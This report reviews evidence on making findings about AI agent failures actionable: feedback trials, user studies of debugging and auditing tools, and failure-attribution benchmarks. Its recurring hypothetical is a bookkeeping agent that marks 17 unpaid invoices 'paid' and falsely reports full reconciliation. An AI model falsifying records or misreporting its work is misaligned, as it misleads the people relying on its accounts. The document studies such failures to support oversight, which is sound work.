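| Adequate pain management | 69.3% → 74.1% | 59.8% → 74.5% |
| Staff measured pain during the shift | 79.3% → 82.7% | 67.5% → 83.1% |
| Staff measured again within an hour of a high score | 18.6% → 23.7% | 14.3% → 24.7% |
| Pain was acceptable, where staff measured it | 85.2% → 87.4% | 87.1% → 86.9% |
| High pain had come down, where staff measured again | 79.5% → 74.2% | 83.3% → 86.3% |

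A 10-point advantage over ordinary feedback would be large in this field, but there are good reasons to discount it. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the suggestions had no effect, a difference at least this big would still turn up about one time in twenty. With only 21 units, a slightly different result in one or two of them could have pushed the p-value above the cut-off.

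The units with suggestions also started almost 10 points behind, and both groups finished at about 74%. Units with low scores have more room to improve, and a score that is low partly through bad luck tends to recover without help. Roos-Blom and colleagues argue that the unequal start mattered little, because both groups still had plenty of room for improvement at the end. That answers the concern that the better units had hit a ceiling, but the weaker units might still have caught up without the suggestions.

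Nearly all of the gain came from measuring pain more often. Based on the trial's counts, 13.5 of the 14.8 points came from additional shifts in which staff measured pain and found it acceptable. Among shifts in which staff measured pain, the share with acceptable scores hardly changed. Most likely, patients were in about as much pain as before and staff were checking more of them. A product team could improve on a similar measure by inspecting more of the bookkeeping agent's runs, even if the agent kept falsifying invoices at the same rate.

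The suggestions may still have reduced pain. More checking uncovers pain that staff would otherwise have missed, which can hide an improvement. Even at the end of the trial, staff remeasured pain within an hour after only about a quarter of high scores, so there is little data on whether treatment worked.

### What the units did with the suggestions

Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions*, reviewed the 234 actions in the units' plans and interviewed staff. A larger share of the actions planned by units without suggestions involved checking the data or exploring possible solutions. Of these units' 81 actions, 65.4% aimed to change practice. Both papers report 87.3% for units with suggestions, but their count of 128 out of 153 gives 83.7%, which is still well above 65.4%.

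The suggestions had a clearer effect on how many actions units planned than on how many they completed. Units that had them planned a median of eight actions to change practice, compared with five in the other group. They completed four, compared with three, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A longer plan may not reflect more commitment, because adding a suggestion to it took only a click.

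The units also planned different kinds of action. Eight of the 11 units without suggestions planned an announcement at a staff meeting, compared with only one of the 10 units with suggestions. Eight of the 10 units with suggestions planned to build or adapt reminders in the electronic patient record, which would probably rank above an announcement in the hospital action hierarchy. The units with suggestions also planned more newsletters and training sessions, so the list encouraged weak actions as well as stronger ones.

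No unit planned to give nurses more freedom to prescribe pain medication, although it was on the list and might have relieved pain more directly than another reminder. Doctors in these units traditionally prescribe the drugs, while nurses monitor the pain and administer them. Changing that was probably beyond the authority of a small improvement team. (Some units may have ignored a suggestion because they already followed it, which the researchers did not check.)

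In the interviews, units without suggestions said they had run out of ideas. Units with the list found some entries too simple or generic but could often turn them into something useful. A list of suggestions can do little about the other problems units reported. Both groups complained of competing work and too little time and staff, and some units doubted the data.

### Feedback GAP and the empty worksheet

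*Feedback GAP* (Ivers, Tu and colleagues, 2013) tested a seemingly similar idea and found no benefit on its main measures. Family doctors at 14 clinics in Ontario, Canada, received a report every six months for two years about their patients with diabetes or heart disease. The report compared each doctor with the top 10% of participants. At half of the clinics, doctors also got a one-page worksheet for setting a goal and writing a plan in the form "if this happens, then I will do that".

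After two years, average systolic blood pressure was 128 in both groups. LDL cholesterol was 2.1 with the worksheet and 2.0 without it, and a score for recommended tests and prescriptions was 72 with it and 70 without. None of these differences was statistically significant. Long-term blood sugar was slightly better in the worksheet group, but it was one of many secondary measures, and the researchers advise caution about it.

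Only 10 of the 22 doctors who received the worksheet completed it, five of them just once. About half of the goals they wrote were results they hoped for, such as more patients with healthy blood pressure, rather than actions they would take.

Interviews with the doctors suggested some reasons. Many practices had nobody assigned to search the records for patients who needed attention, so doctors had little confidence that they could improve. They also weren't strongly committed to the targets. Some doubted that such aggressive targets would help patients, and many worried that working towards them would conflict with treating each patient as an individual. The researchers also suspect that the reports were hard to act on because, for privacy reasons, they gave only totals and did not identify individual patients. Finally, doctors in both groups were asked to plan changes when they filled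 in a new form for claiming training credits, which may have made the groups more alike.

Both groups in Ontario had received a page of suggestions with every report, and the worksheet added only a request to make a plan, so the result is not evidence against suggested actions. The Dutch trial gave every unit an empty plan and gave half of them some ideas to put in it. Together, the trials suggest that asking people to plan adds little, and that giving them ideas may add something. That fits the Cochrane finding that writing the plan with the recipients made no clear difference. But this is again a comparison across trials, and they differed in other ways. The Dutch units had each set up a team to work on pain, and the researchers kept phoning them, whereas the Ontario doctors got a package by courier.

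### Two larger trials, and the unopened report

*Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions* (Stanworth, Walwyn and colleagues, 2022) reports two much larger trials in the UK's National Health Service, whose results count against the Dutch result. One trial covered surgery and the other blood disorders, with about 135 hospital organisations in each.

The existing audit programme sends hospitals a report of about 50 pages. The researchers randomly gave some hospitals a version that began with a summary of at most six pages, with comparisons to other hospitals and specific recommendations. Separately, they gave some hospitals an online toolkit for sharing the findings, setting goals and planning actions.

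The new report did not increase the share of patients who had only appropriate transfusions. Among surgical patients, the share was 17.6% with the new report and 18.4% with the usual one. Among patients with blood disorders, it was 71.4% and 74.4%. The toolkit also made no significant difference in either trial. Some hospitals dropped out, but according to Stanworth and colleagues, the results were still precise enough to rule out the smallest benefit they had considered worthwhile.

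About one in five hospital organisations never downloaded their reports, so the content of the reports may not have been the main problem. Feedback in this programme also often arrives a year or more after staff collect the data, while the Dutch dashboard updated whenever a unit submitted new figures, typically every month.

Reaching the recipient was an even bigger problem in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues, 2023). The trial tested whether doctors in Ontario nursing homes would prescribe fewer risky drugs if their report compared them with better performers or emphasised the risk to patients. All 266 doctors had signed up for the report, but only 76 downloaded it. The trial found no differences between the versions, but it was unlikely to find any when so few doctors saw them. The organisation behind the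 reports now emails them directly.

### When a suggested action is worth including

*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) reports that clinicians who receive disappointing results tend to react in three ways: they think their own patients are a special case, they distrust the data, or they don't know how to improve. A suggested action addresses only the last. A training team that thinks the test tasks were unrealistic will probably ignore advice about its graders until it gets better evidence.

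The recipient also needs control over the outcome. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 English general practices of a package that combined feedback and suggested strategies with visits and computer tools. High-risk prescribing, which doctors control, fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. The package had no effect on diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do. In *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups*, having a member who was already responsible for the issue, such as the group's use of antibiotics, seemed to help groups of doctors agree on specific actions. Nine of the 15 groups did so, while the other six only discussed possible causes.

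Suggested actions therefore seem most useful to recipients who accept the finding, have time to work on it and are short of ideas. Even then the benefit is probably modest, and the direct evidence comes mainly from one small trial. The engineer who maintains the bookkeeping tool might read the evidence and think within minutes of rejecting "paid" when there is no bank reference. The same suggestion would be more useful to a product team with little experience of agents, which might not think of it. Neither the engineer nor the product team could do much with a suggestion to retrain the model.

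A generic list may be enough to start with, since the Dutch units got some use out of one. Matching the help to each recipient's obstacles takes more work, and the gains may be small. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026), another Cochrane review, concluded that strategies tailored this way probably improve practice slightly.

An organisation that sends out many findings about AI agents could run similar trials on its own reports. Ivers and Foy recommend that audit programmes routinely send out different versions at random and keep whichever works better. The organisation could leave the suggested fix out of a random half of its reports and later compare how the agents behave on held-out tests. Counting the fixes that teams plan would be easier, but the Dutch trial shows that this could be misleading.

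## User studies of people diagnosing and fixing AI failures

The Dutch intensive care units planned many more actions than they completed. Studies of people working with AI systems have a similar gap because they separately measure whether people like an explanation, understand it, and then do the right thing. Only the last measure bears directly on fixes. An engineer could find the report about the 17 invoices helpful, explain it correctly to a colleague, and still change the wrong setting.

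### Liking and understanding

Even experts can trust an explanation they don't understand. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools that display how each input affects a model's predictions, and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

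Later studies of laypeople suggest the same. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In one, people preferred a visual explanation to a written one but had trouble interpreting it. In another, SHAP, one of the two tools from the 2020 study, neither improved understanding nor helped people decide how much to trust the system. Interactive explanations improved comprehension in one experiment and reduced it in a later one, possibly because the first concerned student admissions and the second car insurance.

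Schmude and colleagues also interviewed 24 people with little technical knowledge, who had to decide whether to adopt a system, either a health wristband for older people or an algorithm that predicts employment. Participants asked whatever they liked and a researcher answered aloud. Their confidence rose, but some struggled to judge how well they understood the system, and some tried to leave understanding it to someone else. There was no comparison group, so the extra confidence may have been partly justified. Still, a clerk's statement that a report is clear is only weak evidence that it is. The sender would learn more by asking what the clerk plans to do next.

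### What each piece of information is for

Designers can use the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues to ask that question in advance. To build it, they showed doctors a mock patient record in which an AI system recommended a drug dose, and showed teachers a similar screen that recommended computer science courses for students. Participants talked through what they would do with each part of the screen.

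Of the 60 actions in the catalogue, 30 are changes in thinking, such as recognising another option, 17 take place outside the system and 13 within it. Many of the actions in the last two groups involve other people. Participants wanted to consult a colleague, explain a decision to a patient's family or ask for technical support. Information about how to get support led to more actions outside the system than any other kind of information, but participants also wanted to know what would happen after they asked. A teacher said they would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester. A doctor wanted medical questions answered within about 20 minutes.

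The researchers work through the example of a system that scores the risk to a child. Its designer might expect welfare workers to change which cases they investigate when they see a high score. If workers say they would consult a colleague first, the designer could add what colleagues decided in similar cases and how experienced those colleagues were. The same exercise for the bookkeeping clerk might look like this.

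| Information in the clerk's notice | Action it should lead to | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of the 17 invoices | Reopen those invoices | Some are still marked "paid" the next day |
| The engineer's name and when to expect a reply | Report any further false entries to the engineer | The clerk tells a manager, or nobody |
| A warning that the cause is not yet fixed | Check April's entries against the bank record | The clerk closes April without checking |

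This table has no row for an explanation of training rewards because the clerk can't act on it, so the notice should leave it out.

The catalogue is less useful for judging whether an explanation works. Changes of mind made up 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 actions that the researchers coded, or 82%. The researchers had a good reason to include them, since people's beliefs shape what they do. But almost any explanation changes some belief, so a designer who counts "understand the model" as an action could call nearly any explanation actionable. For fixes, it would be safer to count only actions that someone else could observe.

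The totals also don't show how often people act. They count actions coded from 737 quotes, often several per quote, so participants who talked more count for more. Engineers might want different things than doctors and teachers do.

### A robot failure explained to a bystander

Two experiments tested whether people choose the right remedy after an explanation. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. The robot got stuck for one of six reasons: the object was too far away, too close to other objects, hidden, or missing, or the robot was lost or had faulty motors. Participants had to identify the failed action and choose a remedy.

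The researchers divided 45 people recruited online into three groups and showed each person twelve robot failures. One group got no explanation. The second was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not detect the object. The third was also told what in the robot's surroundings had caused the failure, for example that something was hiding the object.

Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action, but people who were also told about the surroundings chose the right remedy significantly more often than those told only about the action. The two groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they found the choice, so researchers who asked only for people's impressions could easily have missed the benefit.

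Describing the surroundings would help because the same failure can have different causes. A robot that "could not move its arm to the desired object" may need someone to bring the object closer or to clear a space around it. Similarly, an engineer who reads only that the bookkeeping agent got an error from the closing tool could blame the tool, the agent or the invoices.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) then ran a larger experiment with 70 people in five groups of 13 to 15. Some explanations now included history, the last action the robot had completed. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, then another twelve with whatever explanation their group received. To test each element of the explanations, the researchers pooled the groups that received it and compared their improvement with that of the groups that didn't.

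| Comparison | Identifying the cause | Choosing the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings against no explanation | Better (p = 0.001) | Better (p = 0.007) |
| Surroundings against failed action only | Better (p = 0.014) | No significant difference reported |
| History against no explanation | Better (p = 0.003) | Better (p = 0.006) |

The second experiment only partly confirms the first. An explanation that described the surroundings was better than none for choosing a remedy, but the only evidence that it was better than naming the failed action is the 2020 result. With so few people in each group, the second experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Explanations that included both history and surroundings also helped people choose remedies for faults they could not see, such as a lost robot (p = 0.044 against no explanation). These are perhaps the faults most similar to those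 of an AI agent, which rarely show in its final message.

The task was much easier than fixing an agent, though. Each failure had one cause and one remedy, and the hand-written explanations were always right, so a participant told that an object was too far away had little left to work out. The researchers also excluded ten people who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, so the results apply only to novices.

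In a further test with 41 people, a model trained on kitchen failures wrote the explanations for failures in an office. Das and colleagues conclude that these explanations worked as well as hand-written ones, because they found no significant difference. But groups of 12 to 15 are too small to show that the two kinds are equally good. Participants chose remedies better with the model's explanations than with none, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The result is encouraging for automated reports, but it probably overstates the model's performance a little, because the researchers trained ten versions and picked the one that did best on the same office failures that participants later saw.

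### Developers debugging teams of agents

Developers know more than the robot's bystanders, but they have much more to read. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) used two failed runs by a team of five agents, one with 71 messages and the other with 90. In one run, the agents gave the wrong number when asked to look up a statistic about a baseball player from 1977. The researchers built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer rewind a run to an earlier message, edit that message and resume the run from there.

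Six people with computer science backgrounds each diagnosed one run with the full tool and another with a version that let them read the messages but not rewind. Five preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages, but participants described the agents' errors equally well with both versions. On average, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before trying an edit.

Eight other people then got a list of the errors the first group had found and 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but even with that feature and a diagnosis, only two succeeded. The agents had consistently failed these tasks, so two may be a respectable result, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the tool helped.

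Even the two successes were not fixes in the sense that matters for a finding. Rewriting a message changes one run, and the next run starts with the same agents. AGDebugger also let participants change the agents' standing instructions or underlying model, which might have produced a lasting fix, but nobody did. From their comments, they seemed to worry about breaking agents whose workings they didn't know. They had the authority to make the change but not the expertise. (Epperson and colleagues add that editing a message is quicker, so developers may turn to the configuration later.)

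Knowing a few facts about the agents might have helped participants. Some reasonably told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites before replying, but this agent could handle only one task at a time. A report could have included that limit in one sentence. Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, since a single success may be luck.

Participants in the *XAGEN* study (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to making real fixes, because they edited the agents' configuration. The researchers deliberately misconfigured two teams of agents, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing, and asked eight people with varied AI experience to improve them. XAGEN draws the agents' run as a flowchart, uses a model to judge each agent's output and lets users add their own comments. Participants rated it higher than a combination of raw logs and a commercial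 monitoring dashboard on all four of the study's scales.

Wang and colleagues say that XAGEN helped people locate failures more easily. Their evidence is ratings and comments, and they left measuring the time taken to find errors and the accuracy of corrections for later work. Participants sometimes copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' new instructions, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own." Copying saves time when the judge is right, but the user may build the judge's mistakes into the next version. The data scientists' excessive trust in their tools in 2020 suggests this risk is real.

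The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why people would welcome a ready answer. One practitioner described going back and forth to work out whether an agent or the surrounding code was at fault. Another said fixing one issue often caused unpredictable problems in new uses of the system.

### Outside auditors' findings in practitioners' hands

Outside auditors may notice problems that developers miss. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students look for harmful biases in an image generator. The students could compare the images from two prompts side by side, then fill in a form about what they found harmful and to whom. They submitted 164 reports, which the researchers showed to ten industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI.

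The practitioners called the reports actionable. They especially valued the explanations of why a particular group might object to an image. Three wanted a severity rating to help them decide what to fix first. Several also used other users' surprise to set priorities, and one of them did so because it predicted how people would react on social media. Deng and colleagues point out that this serves the company's reputation more than the people harmed.

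Dozens of reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask how someone would use the image. To see whether other people could understand the reports, the researchers asked 84 crowdworkers to check them. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases, the research team understood the harm but most checkers did not, possibly because few checkers belonged to the reporter's group. A company that forwards only the reports most checkers understand could therefore miss some of the harms it most needs outsiders to find.

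This study also relied only on practitioners' opinions of whether findings were actionable. The practitioners reviewed findings from outside their own work and had to imagine using them, and the study did not track whether any finding led to a fix.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* by giving auditors AI assistants. They asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, once unaided and once with assistants that suggested attacks, detected failures and drafted reports. The average auditor's success rate rose from 4.0% unaided to 14.2% with the assistants.

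The auditors did not check the assistants' work very hard. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 attacks succeeded by the study's own measure, which may not count quite the same things. Auditors chose the detector's category for 264 of the 275. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. One auditor admitted that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." A practitioner who receives such a report may think that a person and a model independently reached the same conclusion, when the person has only accepted the model's. The report should therefore include what the auditor decided before seeing the model's verdict, or state that the auditor made no such judgement.

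The researchers also asked four e-commerce practitioners what they would need before acting on the results. The practitioners wanted to know how much the audit had covered and how each finding had come about. They wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair, and to have evidence that the auditing assistants were reliable and up to date.

Coverage is easy to leave out of a report. Six failures in ten attempts indicate a much higher failure rate than six in a thousand, and an auditor who never tried a certain kind of attack can't say that the system resists it. The request for repeatable attacks matches the replay in the bookkeeping engineer's report. Four people are too few to establish what most practitioners need, but both requests make sense for anyone who has to check a fix.

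### Does tailoring help?

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *EUCA* that explanations should fit the user's role, task and goal. For example, someone selling a house might want an AI valuation explained so they can raise the price, while the estate agent might want to know why it differs from their own. They asked 32 laypeople to select and sort cards showing 12 forms of explanation. This method can show which explanations people prefer, but not whether those explanations improve their decisions.

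A job title may also be a poor guide to what someone wants to know. Schmude and colleagues found in interviews that people who saw high risks in a system asked why an institution wanted to use it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Two safety leads with different worries about a system might therefore want different reports.

Separate versions of a report help only if different types of recipient do best with different versions, as measured by the share who make the right change after reading. Suppose 80% of engineers make the right change after a detailed report and 60% after a short one, compared with 40% and 30% of clerks. Engineers gain twice as much from the detail, but the detailed report is better for both groups, so everyone should get it. If only 20% of clerks made the right change after the detailed report, they would do better with the short one, and separate versions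 would be worth producing.

None of the experiments and tool studies here provides these figures.

| Study | Did expertise vary? | Did authority vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | No, novices only | No |
| Epperson and colleagues | Yes, but with too few people to compare | No, everyone could change the agents |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, but with too few people to compare | No, everyone could change the configuration |
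| Deng and colleagues | Students and practitioners did different tasks | Not as a separate factor |
| Park and colleagues | Students and practitioners did different tasks | Not as a separate factor |

The best evidence on expertise comes from Epperson and colleagues, who observed that people found agents easier to steer if they knew how the agents worked. No study varied authority on its own, so none could test how it interacts with expertise. This gap is serious because the hosting companies understood their security notices well enough and still left the repairs to their customers.

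A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit engineers and office staff and give each person the bookkeeping agent's trajectory, a test copy of the accounting software, and a randomly chosen version of the report. A random half of each group would be allowed to change the tool's permissions, while the rest could only change the agent's instructions or pass the finding on. The researchers would then run the changed agent on unfamiliar ledgers. For people without permission to change the tool, sending the finding to the right engineer would also count as a success.

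The difficulty is getting enough participants. An experiment needs about 90 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%. Showing that the rise differs between engineers and office staff takes several times as many people. The two parts of the AGDebugger study had six and eight participants.

### The case for one shared record

Separate reports can give different causes for the same failure. The bookkeeping engineer's version attributes it to a permission, while the training team's lists a reward as a possible cause. Both may be right, but each team could read the other's version as proof that the problem is someone else's to fix. If a second run disproves the diagnosis, someone also has to correct every copy, and a recipient with an old one may make a change that no longer makes sense. A single record, like the layered one that Preece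 and colleagues proposed, needs only one correction.

In Park and colleagues' dashboard, for example, a practitioner starts with totals by attack strategy, type of failure or type of product, then clicks through to the conversation and the auditor's report. The dashboard also shows the detector's verdict where it differs from the auditor's. Showing these disagreements would be valuable for findings about agents, because people who write separate summaries are likely to play disagreements down.

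Recipients may not look through a shared record. One practitioner complained that the dashboard had "a lot of rows to click into", and most website owners in Stock and colleagues' experiment never opened the linked reports, so anything the recipient has to do should be in the message itself. Some evidence also can't be shared with everyone. For example, the training team's record might contain other customers' ledgers, which the wholesaler's clerk has no right to see.

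A sensible compromise is to keep one record of the evidence, with access limits where necessary, and send each recipient a short note. The note would give the requested change, the reason, the deadline and the test, with figures taken from the record. The two bookkeeping reports could stay much as they are, as long as both link to the same record and each mentions the other suspected cause. The clerk would still get a plain list of invoices.

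None of these studies compared a shared record with separate reports or counted how often separate reports conflict, so the case for a shared record rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. To count conflicts with little effort, an organisation could take its last fifty findings and compare the cause, severity and status in every version it sent out.

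## Tests of models at finding the cause of another agent's failure

A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong fix, and people tend to accept a diagnosis they are given, as the students who audited the shopping chatbot did. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often models find the right cause. They give a model the log of a failed run, ask which agent and which step caused the failure, and compare its answer with the answer from human experts.

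### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the target that much of the later work uses. Let τ be the trajectory, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the new trajectory τ(t). The mistake at step t is a decisive error if

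Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

which means that correcting this one step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

Many systems divide a task among agents with different roles, so the experts also name the agent that acted at step t*.

Here is the bookkeeping agent's run, shortened to five steps. The run succeeds if the books contain no false entries and the clerk knows which invoices are unpaid.

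| Step | What the agent did | What a correction would have changed | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned to match invoices to payments, then close the month | Nothing to correct | No |
| 2 | Found payments for 195 of the 212 invoices | Nothing to correct | No |
| 3 | Tried to close the month and got an error | Nothing to correct, since the attempt did no harm | No |
| 4 | Marked the other 17 as paid | It would have left them open and told the clerk | Yes, and earliest |
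| 5 | Closed the month and reported that everything was reconciled | It would have reopened the 17 and told the clerk | Yes |

Steps 4 and 5 both qualify, so step 4, the earlier one, is the decisive error. But if the plan at step 1 had been to get every invoice to "paid" and then close the month, correcting the plan would probably have prevented the false entries too, and the label would move to step 1. Someone who saw only the label would look at the instructions behind the plan and might never check the tool that accepted the entries, although both need fixing.

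Other papers define the cause of a failure differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this definition, if a second agent was supposed to check the books and missed the false entries, that agent would be to blame. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) marks the first mistake, even if the agent later recovers from it.

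A model can therefore give a sensible answer and still get no credit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from runs where the agent had left out something it should have done. GPT-4o tended to name an early root cause, while the labels marked the later step at which the agent gave up. When the researchers explained the labelling rule, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, but it would still have scored higher on both by always naming the last step.

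### How the benchmarks are built

The first benchmark, Who&When, comes from the same paper as the definition. It has 184 logs of failed attempts at questions that required tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. Agent-level accuracy is the share of logs in which a model's answer matches the experts' label for the agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it matches their label for the exact step.

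Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, labelled 170 failed runs from settings such as retail customer service and cloud-server incidents. They marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered and sorted these failures into nine categories:

- ignoring instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- calling a tool incorrectly
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding what the user wanted
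- having too little information from the user
- having no tool for the request
- running into a safety or access block
- a system fault

The categories could help an overseer decide who should receive a finding. For example, a missing tool or a system fault is a job for an engineer, while invented information may need the training team.

Later benchmarks have longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. TRAVERSE (Rahman and colleagues) mixes 885 runs that contain a mistake with 538 that do not, so a model also has to recognise when nothing went wrong. TraceElephant (Chen, Wang and colleagues) has 220 failures and records everything each agent received as well as what it wrote.

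Experts often disagree about the cause before they discuss it. Kappa and alpha in the table measure agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

| Benchmark | Agreement between human annotators |
|---|---|
| Who&When | Each annotator was unsure of 15–30% of their labels |
| AgentRx | Kappa 0.89, on 30 runs |
| TraceElephant | Alpha 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
| LongRCA Bench | Same role in 66% of pairs, same step in 40% |
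| TRAVERSE | Kappa 0.77 for whether there was a mistake, 0.73 for where |

In *LongRCA Bench*, 38% of annotator pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Annotators agreed more in TRAVERSE, perhaps because its runs are shorter and because finding the first mistake doesn't require imagining how the run would otherwise have gone.

Some of the final labels may also be wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 cases from Who&When and considered 14 labels uncertain. In seven of those cases, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The figures are rough because there are so few cases, but they suggest that problems with the labels account for a fair part of the models' low scores.

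### Accuracy in 2025 and now

In the original tests, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of logs, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have since achieved much better results in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The Who&When rows below are for models that were not given the correct answer to the original question, while the TraceElephant row is for models that were.

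| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team, 2025 | 53% | 9% |
| Who&When, hand-built team, Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, assembled teams, 2025 | 51% | 17% |
| Who&When, assembled teams, Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% |
| TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | 51% | 24% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs, best of five models | 65% | 32% |
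| TRAVERSE, software tasks | – | 27% |
| TRAVERSE, computer-use tasks | – | 32% |

For the assembled teams, picking a step at random would have been right 19% of the time, slightly more often than the 2025 methods.

Better methods explain much of the progress since then. Liao and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o, which was also the main model in the 2025 tests. On the 200-run version of *LongRCA Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17% of runs when it read the whole log at once and in 30% with the benchmark researchers' own method. A smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 27% with that method. Later models may well do better.

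The Who&When scores probably overstate how well the methods work elsewhere. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran five existing methods with the same model on Who&When and on the benchmark with longer runs. Step-level accuracy was 30–36% on Who&When and 3–13% on the longer runs, but the tasks also differed in ways other than length.

Accuracy can also mislead when the labels are predictable. On one set of retail tasks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, always blaming the last step was right 96% of the time. In *LongRCA Bench*, always blaming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have been right 40% of the time, against 51% for the best method. An overseer that reports the accuracy of its diagnoses should therefore also report how accurate a fixed guess would have been.

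An approximate answer may be enough for someone who will read the log anyway. On the hand-built team's logs in Who&When, a model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of cases. The methods were also more reliable about patterns across runs than about single runs. All three 2025 methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused that team's failures. This is encouraging for reports to a training team, but the result covers only one team of agents.

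### Ways of reading a log

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Another is to show the model one step at a time, ask whether a mistake has occurred yet, and stop at the first yes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested both on the hand-built team's logs. Models that read the whole log at once identified the right agent in 57% of cases and the exact step in 4%, while models that read step by step identified the agent in 36% and the step in 8%. Presumably a model needs the whole log to judge which agent was responsible but loses track of details in a long text. When the first method was used to choose the agent and the second to search only that agent's steps, step-level accuracy rose to 12%, but the combination cost almost nine times as much as a single reading.

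Newer methods first work out which steps depended on which. Liao and colleagues' method does this in five stages:

1. It finds the step at which the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It traces these links backwards from the visible failure, then reads forwards along them and notes where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents kept trying the same thing without progress.
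4. It selects up to four candidate steps.
5. It asks a model whether repairing each candidate would have saved the run.

For the bookkeeping agent, the trace would run from the false final message back to the 17 "paid" entries at step 4. No payment in the bank record could have produced those entries, so the error must have entered at that step. When the researchers removed the tracing and kept only the search for loops, step-level accuracy on the hand-built team's logs fell from 33% to 2%.

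Methods differ in how strictly they define the links between steps. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links two steps only if the first came before the second and was both necessary and sufficient for it. A model has to judge necessity and sufficiency from the text, so the graph is less rigorous than it looks. *Diagnosing with Insights* also reports a large gain from graphs. On another set of failures, its method found the exact step in 28–31% of cases, compared with 2–4% for a model that only read the log.

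AgentRx instead checks the log against rules. A model writes the rules from the descriptions of the tools, any company policy and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For the bookkeeping agent, one rule might require a matching payment in the bank record whenever a step sets an invoice to "paid". Ordinary code checks the rules that concern structured data, and a model checks the rest. A second model then reads the log with the list of violations and picks the first violation that is enough to explain the failure.

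In retail tasks, the violations raised step-level accuracy from 30% to 43%. They added only about two points in the cloud-incident tasks, where the logs were short and the model was already right 80% of the time. The cheaper version of the method costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone. A company can easily afford that for the failures it wants to investigate, though perhaps not for every run.

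Barke and colleagues also describe how correctly detected violations can mislead a model about the cause of a failure. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around that belief. The strongest evidence in the list of violations was a safety block near the end, at step 51, so the model blamed the block. In another run, a server was unreachable, but the model blamed the agent's query because most of the violations were about how it was written. An engineer who received only that diagnosis would have rewritten a sound query.

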